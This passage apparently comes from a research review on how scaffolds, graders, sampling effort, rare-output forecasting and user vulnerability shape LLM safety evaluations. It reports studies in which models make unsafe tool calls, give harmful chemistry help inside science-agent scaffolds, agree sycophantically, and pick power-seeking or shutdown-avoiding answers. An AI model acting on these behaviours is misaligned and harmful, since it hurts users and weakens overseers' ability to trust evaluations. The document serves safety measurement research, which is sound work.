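Map-reduce also had opposite effects on different benchmarks. The TruthfulQA score fell by 19.3 points, while the score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4. The pooled figure of −7.3 therefore depends on weighting each benchmark by its number of questions. The rise on XSTest and OR-Bench is also ambiguous, because GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 correctly refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

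Gringras reports that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the four benchmarks define "safe" differently and differ greatly in difficulty. For one model on one benchmark, DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the gap between the best and worst configurations was 47.5 points. (The study also estimates how reliably a combined score separates models, with a coefficient of 0.251 and a very wide interval.)

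### How map-reduce loses the question

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but when the model splits a question into sub-questions in the map-reduce scaffold, it usually leaves out the lettered options. Each worker receives only its own sub-question and answers it as an open-ended question. The reducer receives the original question with its options and has to turn the workers' answers into a letter.

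Gringras confirmed this by recording the text of each call in 150 map-reduce runs. The calls that split up the task contained answer options in 75 cases. The options appeared in none of the 150 calls to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

A further test put the options back into every worker's prompt for 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers in direct calls, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, recovering about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, with wide intervals. Llama 4 recovered none of its smaller loss. Missing options therefore seem to explain much of the drop for some models, though the restored prompts also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped. In an earlier summary, Gringras attributed 40–89% of the drop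 to disruption of the format "rather than genuine alignment failure", but the revision no longer divides the effect this way.

Two controls make it unlikely that extra reasoning or extra calls caused the drop. On 200 questions, asking models to reason step by step in a single call changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points. In a separate experiment, three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, this setup and direct calls each got 772 out of 1,100 correct.

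The sycophancy results need another explanation, since some models improved. In these questions, the pressure to agree comes from the user's description of themselves. If a sub-question leaves out the user's politics and opinions, the worker sees no view to agree with. Llama 4's sub-questions mentioned such details for 26% of the questions and Opus 4.6's for 50%. Llama 4 resisted agreeing 35.8% of the time when the details were left out and 12.4% when they were included, compared with 11.0% in direct calls. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 46.0% without the details, 18.7% with them and 49.0% in direct calls.

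How often these details got through cannot explain everything. If they had got through as rarely with Opus 4.6 as with Llama 4, Opus 4.6's two rates would still give an overall score of only about 39%, 10 points below its direct score. Gringras did this analysis after seeing the data, and the questions with and without such details may differ in other ways. Four of the five models also scored between 29.8% and 33.4% under map-reduce, though their direct scores ranged from 11.0% to 49.0%. A scaffold that garbles questions could produce this pattern, because the answers would then depend less on which model gave them.

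### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Gringras tested the answer format separately because of the loss of options. Five of the models answered 220 questions twice, once with options and once without. The table pools the models' results and gives the number of questions in brackets.

| Questions | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
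| Sycophancy (70) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (30) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (60) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (10) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (50) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the answer format moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and could change which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. One possible reason is that multiple-choice questions list the agreeable answer as an option, while a model writing freely has to come up with it.

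The two formats also had different graders. A simple program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, and a language model judged the open answers. If that judge was lenient, open answers would look safer than they were. Open answers scored lower on MMLU, which is evidence against the judge being lenient about everything. But each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so the judge could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on general knowledge. The study did not use human graders who were unaware of each answer's original format, which could help settle this.

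### When the grader makes the finding

An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keyword rules to decide whether a model had refused a request. The revision uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the pre-registered plan required. The two graders agreed only moderately on 11,622 answers (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The keyword rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. With the language model as grader, an apparent 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, and the share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

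Extracting the chosen letter from a multiple-choice answer can also introduce errors. Llama 4 often discusses several options before settling on one, and taking the last letter in its answer instead of an earlier one raised its BBQ score in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, a faulty rule counted the pronoun "I" as an answer, as in "I can determine that...". Two frameworks seemed to differ by 48 points on factual questions, but the gap shrank to 15 once Gringras corrected the rule. The mistake was found only when someone read the raw answers next to their scores.

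Unreadable answers raise a similar problem. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers had no letter the program could extract. Counting these as unsafe gives a loss of 14.7 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and leaving them out gives 10.7. The first figure is more useful to a company whose product would fail on such answers, while the second is closer to how the model chose when its answer was readable.

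Opus 4.6 was also the main tool that Gringras used to build the test software, so the software may suit it in subtle ways. An advantage mainly in direct calls would exaggerate the model's fall under map-reduce. Without Opus 4.6, the pooled map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, still clearly different from zero, but the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer statistically significant. An independent team would have to repeat the study with software built another way to rule out subtler effects.

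### Changed behaviour or a changed instrument

In the formula r(c) = Σ p(x | c) · h(x; c), a score can change because the model produces different outputs, which changes p, or because the grader judges outputs differently, which changes h. An evaluator can isolate the second cause by running a new grader over stored outputs. The outputs are fixed, so any change in the score comes from the grader. Regrading stored outputs in this way removed the basis for the DeepSeek finding above.

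If the grader is fixed, a change in score means that the outputs changed, but perhaps not in the way the benchmark was meant to measure. A worker that never saw the answer options was answering a different question, so its wrong answer is poor evidence of bias or dishonesty. Gringras estimated how much of the change came from the missing information by restoring it. When the format and the grader both change, as in the comparison of multiple-choice and open answers, the score alone cannot show which one caused the difference.

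The multi-agent scaffold is a clearer case of changed behaviour, because the model saw the full question and options and the same program read its answers. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% where it doesn't. A critic looking for bias apparently made models reluctant to give answers that the text supported. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied only the strength of the instruction to look for bias. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while aggressive ones lowered it in all six, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral). The wording inside a scaffold can therefore matter more than its architecture. Whether the result counts as less safe depends on whether a biased answer or an unhelpful one is worse for the user.

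Whether an effect is an artefact also depends on how people will use the model. Users seldom send lettered options, so a scaffold would rarely drop them in a product. But the same scaffold could drop a patient's mention of an allergy from a medical question, and the patient would get a worse answer even though the model's character had not changed. A company that runs map-reduce needs the score for the whole system, while someone who wants to know about the model's values needs the comparison with the information restored.

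### Do the small average effects rescue questionnaires?

The near-zero pooled results for ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds across six models are weaker evidence against Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young than they first appear. Of the four differences Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe, these scaffolds changed mainly the intermediate processing. The input was still a short benchmark question, and the output was still a letter or a short text. The ReAct version had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function for the prompt itself, none of which could cause harm, and the models used a tool in just 24% of the runs. The results suggest that extra steps alone need not change the average much, but they don't show what a model does when it can send money or open medical records.

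Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested more directly whether safety behaviour in chat carries over to tool use, using five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for plain chat and others for a model with tools, such as a tool for making wire transfers. Fixed rules flagged forbidden actions, for example a transfer with no approval. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting.

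For some models, a refusal in chat barely predicted whether the model would make an unsafe tool call. Based on the published rates, Qwen made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and about 62% of those it had not. Llama-3.1-70B's refusals carried over better, with unsafe calls on 23% and about 48% respectively. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is misleading because it reflects how rarely the model used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

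Here too, part of the gap could come from how it was measured. A language model graded the chat replies, while rules graded the tool calls. False alarms probably explain little of the gap, since the rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests. The prompts are a bigger concern, because the versions with tools named specific tools and the chat versions did not. A chat reply may also decline because the model has no means of carrying out the request, which *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from refusing because the request is harmful. "I can't transfer money" may simply be true in chat, and a grader that counted it as a refusal would overstate how much the tools reduced safety.

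Activations provide evidence that does not depend on either grader. Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat. With tools present, activation along this direction was lower in four of the five models, and in all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The change in activation along this direction explains only part of the gap. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to look for the part of an agent's input that causes the change.

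More capable models also show large effects, at least with some scaffolds. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both without a scaffold and inside five scaffolds for scientific work. They used the same judges throughout and counted a model as giving harmful help on a request if at least one of three answers was harmful. Without a jailbreak, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of requests with no scaffold, 2% inside STELLA, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. None of the five scaffolds raised the rate for the newest model, GPT-6-Luna, when there was no jailbreak.

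Some of that increase could come from improved capability. The judges counted only answers that advanced the harmful aim, so a scaffold that improves a model's chemistry can turn a useless answer into a harmful one without making the model more willing to help. On 50 general science questions, Biomni raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 62% to 70%. That gain seems too small to explain a twelvefold rise in harmful answers, but the model's skill at these particular chemistry tasks may have improved more.

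These results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's main claim that a model's good record in chat does not show that it will behave well as an agent. The size of the gap depends on both the model and the scaffold. They propose testing agents in realistic settings that offer real opportunities to misbehave, and checking these tests on models that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If a test fails to catch those models, its clean results for other models are weak evidence of safety. They still accept questionnaires for narrow risks in products that are only chatbots.

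The results of an agent test also apply to a particular set-up, and small parts of the set-up can matter a great deal. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested six frontier models and found that the wording of the system prompt alone moved the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. Scaffolds can also make a model safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in a scaffold without a refusal mechanism, but refused over 90% of them once the scaffold included a safety check and offered refusal as an action. A refusal rate of zero is weak evidence about a model that has no proper way to refuse. But GPT-4o's score for harm done also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07, so the change in scaffold affected what the agent did as well as how evaluators could record it.

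## Rare outputs and elicitation effort

Even with the persona and scaffold fixed, evaluators can miss misbehaviour in a context they have tested, because a model may misbehave only once in thousands of outputs. Their findings depend partly on their *elicitation effort*, which can mean trying one prompt more times, searching over many prompts, or training the model further.

### Repeating one prompt

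If a model misbehaves with probability p on a fixed prompt, and its outputs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in k outputs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a prompt produces a behaviour with probability p = 0.0001 per output, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 outputs is about 63%, as with contexts drawn at random. If the behaviour appears in none of k outputs, we can rule out only rates above roughly 3/k, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean outputs are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 cases a day for a prompt that users send a million times a day.

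Very small samples can look reassuring. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts when tested with three outputs per prompt at temperature 0. But three clean outputs rule out only failure rates above 63%, even if the outputs are independent, and at temperature 0 they are nearly identical. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which drew 100 outputs for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, concludes that shallow testing underestimates the risk of failure. Shallow testing does underestimate the share of prompts that can produce a failure, but even one output per prompt gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the average failure rate across prompts.

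Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs at temperature 1, without any jailbreak, for each of the 313 harmful requests from their greedy test. They then counted the requests that led to at least one harmful output.

| Model | Harmful with one greedy output | Harmful at least once in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
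| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of outputs, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. A request counts in full in the right-hand column even if only one of its 10,000 outputs was harmful, so that column doesn't measure the chance that a user gets a harmful answer.

Errors by the judge model matter much more in this kind of count than in a test with one output per request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of requests will seem to fail even if the model is perfectly safe. Olmo's result suggests the judge did better than that. A false-alarm rate shared by all requests and models could not be much above 2 in 100,000, or the judge would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. At that rate, false alarms could explain all of Olmo's figure but not Llama-3.1-8B's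 74%. The judge might still make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's.

With repeated attempts, the share of requests that have produced a harmful output grows more slowly than the formula for a single prompt suggests, because requests differ in how often they produce one. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every attempt at one request has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over many requests can shrink more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if enough requests have success rates close to zero. The paper finds this power law for several frontier systems on 159 harmful prompts, but not for Llama 3 8B.

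Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of rates to make forecasts. They assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, α, describes how the rates thin out near zero, and a smaller α means more requests with very low rates. If A(n) is the share of requests with at least one harmful output after n attempts each, the forecast for a larger number N is

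A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)ᵅ.

For example, if 60% of requests have led to a harmful output after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. If every request had the same chance of producing a harmful output on each attempt, the forecast would be 99.99%. In the paper's experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction. The average error for a simpler method was 12.04 points.

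A comparison based on single attempts can reverse with more attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that succeeded less often on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. They also warn that α describes only one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. Their statistical model allows no rates of exactly zero, so it implies that every request eventually leads to a harmful output, which no finite test can confirm.

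### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 outputs for every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw outputs from a second model, the *proposal*, which misbehaves more often than the model under test, and then correct for the difference. If q(x | c) is the proposal's probability of producing output x in context c, the misbehaviour rate can be written as

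r(c) = Σ q(x | c) · [p(x | c) / q(x | c)] · h(x; c), summed over all outputs x.

The two q terms cancel, which leaves the original definition of r(c). To estimate the rate, the evaluator draws k outputs from the proposal, gives each harmful one the weight p(x | c)/q(x | c), adds up the weights and divides by k.

Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.001, and the proposal produces them half the time, in the same mix as the original model. Each harmful output then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 48 of 100 outputs are harmful, the estimate is 48 × 0.002/100 = 0.00096. Its standard error is about 0.0001, and direct sampling from the original model would need roughly 100,000 outputs to match it. With only 100 direct outputs, the evaluator would most likely see no harmful output.

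The savings were smaller in practice because real proposals change the mix of harmful outputs, which makes the weights vary. Angell and colleagues matched their direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. They also tested the method on sycophancy and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and had the greatest advantage when the behaviour was rare.

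The estimate can be trusted only if the proposal can produce every output that the original model can and is close enough to the behaviour being measured. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate estimate generally takes about eᴰ samples. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more probable an output is under the distribution of interest than under the proposal. If D is 5, about 150 samples are enough, but if D is 10, it takes about 22,000. Long answers need more samples than short ones because divergence adds up over the pieces of a text, so a difference of only 0.02 per piece reaches 10 after 500 pieces.

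A poor proposal can also give a wrong estimate with no visible sign of trouble, even though the method is right on average. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful outputs is 0.001, and half of those outputs are of a kind that the proposal produces only once in 10,000 outputs. A run of 500 outputs will miss this kind about 95% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In most of the other runs, a single output of this kind will appear with a weight of 5 and add 0.01 to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate.

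Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct outputs per request, excluding requests that produced no harmful output. The check therefore provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. For one question, their estimate for Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible amount of direct sampling. The judge can also be wrong, and a capable misaligned model might cause harm that the judge fails to recognise. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models. The tests covered only single-turn requests to models without step-by-step reasoning.

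Another drawback is specific to agents. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. This concern is minor when the outputs are text that only a judge model reads, but serious when they are actions taken with real tools.

Estimates that take less compute made it possible to measure how much harmless rewording matters. On the question about xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose even more steeply than Phi-4's, from about one in ten million to 28%. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so Angell and colleagues also sampled new outputs directly for 100 of the requests. With 100 outputs each, the share of requests that led to harm was 11% in the original wording and 61% in the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B,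 and 5% and 31% for Phi-4. Rewording therefore had a large effect even when measured without importance sampling. A precise rate from thousands of outputs for one wording can still be a poor guide to the rate when another user words the question differently.

### Forecasting the worst of many untested prompts

A deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can test, and some of the untested ones will produce unsafe outputs at higher rates than any tested prompt. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, can be used to estimate how high those rates go. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

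Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to misbehaviour rates. They convert each tested prompt's rate into a score,

ψ = −log(−log r(c)),

which rises with the rate but has no upper limit. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to prompts too rare for the test to contain.

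Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 0.5 to the score. Converting the scores back to rates gives the following.

| Share of prompts above this rate (invented) | Score | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
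| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

If the worst rate among 1,000 test prompts was around 1%, the evaluator would therefore expect a rate near 19% for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced these in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

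Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific sentence written by the researchers, because a computer can calculate that probability without sampling. Answers that gave the same information in different words did not count. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest rate would exceed one half.

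In another experiment, they varied the context instead of the question. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no tested system prompt has made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were closer together, at 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the bell curve. As with the multiple-choice benchmarks in the scaffolding study, the answers may not match what the model would do in an open-ended task.

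Angell and colleagues can estimate the rate of harmful answers in general, instead of the rate of one sentence as in this work. Their own forecasts are more cautious because they use the observed distribution of rates without fitting a line, so they cannot predict a rate above the highest one in the test. These forecasts closely matched the results for a set of prompts little more than twice the size of the test, but that is weak evidence about how accurate forecasts would be for a thousand times as many prompts.

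### Where the forecasts fail

Schwarzer and Niekum mathematically separate several sources of error in a forecast made by fitting a straight line to ten points. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the true relationship can make it too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed, the forecast will be too low, possibly by a lot.

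In one constructed example, 0.32% of prompts are of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while 891 prompts in deployment have a 94% chance of containing at least one. A method that uses only the common prompts cannot forecast the result in deployment unless rates on those prompts carry information about rates on the dangerous kind.

The problem also appears with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low. The models were all open-weight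 and the misbehaviour was mild, but the consistent direction of the error is a reason for caution about using such forecasts as upper bounds.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by fine-tuning it until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and 14 in a simple navigation task. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge that, as is usual when training against a measure, the model may score better without being safer.

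Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that small samples can give false evidence of effects on extreme outputs. The study examined the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme values thin out. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the inputs of a small Qwen model seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The smaller sample had passed a standard test of whether the fitted curve matched the data.

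Zhou also found that toxicity scores capped at 1 pile up near that limit and distort the estimate. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem because their score has no upper limit. They also need only a usable prediction of the highest rate, which is less demanding than comparing the shapes of two tails. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index takes about 31,400 prompts per model, so claims that one model's extremes are worse in shape, and not just in size, need far larger tests than most evaluators run.

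All these forecasts assume that deployment brings more prompts of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt to a model and that people put new models to new uses. Even a small shift in the mix of prompts may make the forecast wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have extremes that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. The forecast only extends a test to more draws from the same distribution π, so an evaluator still needs evidence that π matches deployment, for example from production traffic.

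### What a failure found with effort shows

The three forms of effort support different conclusions about ordinary use. Repeated attempts change neither the model nor the context. An evaluator who draws 10,000 outputs for one prompt does the same thing as 10,000 users who each send it once, so a rate measured this way applies directly to those users. For a popular question, 10,000 attempts may be no more than an hour's normal use.

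A search over prompts selects the context without changing the model. It can prove that a context with a high r(c) exists, but that context contributes π(c) · r(c) to the overall rate, and the search may provide no information about π(c). Suppose an evaluator tests 100,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and finds one on which the model misbehaves half the time. The evaluator can estimate that such prompts make up about 1 in 100,000 of ordinary use and cause about 5 incidents per million turns. With only one example, the true figure could be a fortieth of that or more than five times as high. If an optimisation program wrote the prompt instead, the evaluator would have no basis for even this rough estimate.

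Jones and colleagues describe two errors optimisation can cause. It can find misbehaviour too rare to occur in practice, and it can miss misbehaviour that will occur, because it searched among the wrong sort of prompts or got stuck on a mediocre one. Finding nothing after a long search is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the amount of computing suggests. Unnatural prompts can still be harmful. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that very rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution changes, especially if an adversary chooses the change. For example, π(c) is no longer close to zero once somebody publishes a prompt that works.

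Further training changes a model's weights, so the rate an evaluator measures afterwards is not the original model's rate. If a model gives dangerous instructions after a little extra training, it probably had the knowledge already, which is a practical concern when anyone can download and retrain the weights. But the result is weak evidence about what the original model tends to do, since the evaluator's training may have created the tendency. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small amount of training can create a broad tendency.

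More elicitation effort can also make it harder to tell from failures which model is safer. In Angell and colleagues' figures, with one greedy output per request, Llama-3.2-1B was about ten times as likely as Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmfully. With 10,000 outputs per request, it was only 1.3 times as likely to do so at least once, because the smaller model answered almost every request harmfully at least once. But the extra outputs did help distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B. No single level of effort distinguishes every pair of models, so evaluators should report results at several levels, with the number of attempts and prompts used at each.

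### Maximum effort for capability, matched effort for propensity

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have good reason to try as hard as they can to elicit them. A model has a capability if it usually succeeds under favourable conditions, so a failure may only reflect a bad prompt or scaffold, and more effort rules out these explanations. Evaluators less often overestimate what a model can do. Enough training can teach a model a skill it lacked, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts does not usually succeed, even if one success is enough for a user who can recognise it.

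Propensity doesn't work this way, because the conditions are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' account, more capability always helps with a task, whereas a propensity has an ideal band for each task. The same level of caution can be too high for one task and too low for another, so there is no maximum to look for. Their experiments and the procedure in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* both use prompts to move a model to different levels of a trait, from −3 to +3. If the right prompt can put a model at either end of the scale, the most extreme reading shows how easily people can steer the model rather than how it behaves without steering.

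Heavy effort can still be justified in propensity tests. It can catch misbehaviour that tests on typical prompts would miss because it needs a particular cue, as in the work on conditional misalignment. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even a very rare context deserves attention. These are good reasons to search widely for dangerous contexts, but the evaluator then has to estimate separately how often each one will arise, or readers may mistake a worst case for a tendency.

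In tests for misuse, the elicitation effort should match the effort that people misusing the model will make, which varies from person to person. Suppose a model answers a harmful request once in 10,000 times. Out of a million people who want the answer, 999,000 ask once and 1,000 run a script that asks 1,000 times. About 100 of those who ask once will succeed, as will about 95 of those who run a script. The script users are one in a thousand of the total but nearly half of those who get a harmful answer.

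## Who is asking, and whether it looks like a test

People who send a model the same request differ in how often they try and in which advice could harm them. The model may answer differently depending on who the user appears to be, and it may also behave differently when the user seems to be an evaluator.

### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Reddit posts to produce six general questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt or losing weight, and included nothing about the person asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then described imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, giving 14 facts about each, such as income, debts, health and family situation.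 The researchers kept three clients per level for each theme.

OpenAI's o3, a language model, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). A score of 5 means safe, 4 moderately safe and 3 somewhat unsafe. The model rated each answer for a generic user and again for particular clients. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and subject | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
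|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

Scores for highly vulnerable clients were 1.8 to 2.2 points lower than those for a generic user, while scores for clients of low vulnerability were slightly higher. A rating that ignores the user is therefore much too lenient for highly vulnerable clients and a little too strict for those of low vulnerability.

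The models were not told who was asking, so the output probabilities p(x | c) were the same for every client and only the judge's verdict h(x; c) changed. In the scaffolding experiments, a change in h usually meant a grading error, but here it can reflect a real difference in harm, because the user is part of the context.

One of the clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asked how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommended weighing once or twice a week, measuring the waist, and eating slightly less if the numbers did not fall. This kind of tracking can trigger a relapse, and the model advised consulting a professional after disordered eating only at the end of its response.

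Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the model first suggests a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues count this as harmful because his debt costs more than 20% a year while savings earn about 4%. But the model next suggested paying off expensive debt, and at those rates a month's delay on $3,500 would cost about $47. They also worry that terms such as "CD ladders" might put him off acting, which is harder to check.

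No human experts validated the judge's ratings. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured by seeing the same pattern for three models and two subjects, but the same judge produced all six results, so a bias in the judge would also produce that pattern. For example, a profile full of hardships might lower the score regardless of the advice. Researchers could check this by giving the judge profiles with hardships irrelevant to the question.

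The clients are also not a sample of real users, so averaging the scores into an overall figure requires assuming what share of users has each level of vulnerability. Suppose 70% of users have low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high. GPT-5's financial advice would then average 5.3, better than its generic score of 5.0, even though one user in ten would get advice rated 3.2.

### When the model knows who is asking

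Real users often mention their circumstances. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. This time the models could adapt to these facts, so p could change as well. Average scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but were still about a point below the generic ratings.

The facts helped more in finance than in health. With five facts, the average gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable clients was 0.7 to 0.9 points in finance and 1.3 to 1.4 in health. The measure seems to count differences in either direction, and the gap for clients with low vulnerability was also around 0.7 to 0.8. Much of the remaining gap in finance may therefore be ordinary disagreement between ratings, but the gap in health is too large to be explained that way.

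It made no significant difference whether the researchers added the facts that professionals ranked most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the professionals' agreement with one another was 0.84 on debt but only 0.15 on substance use.

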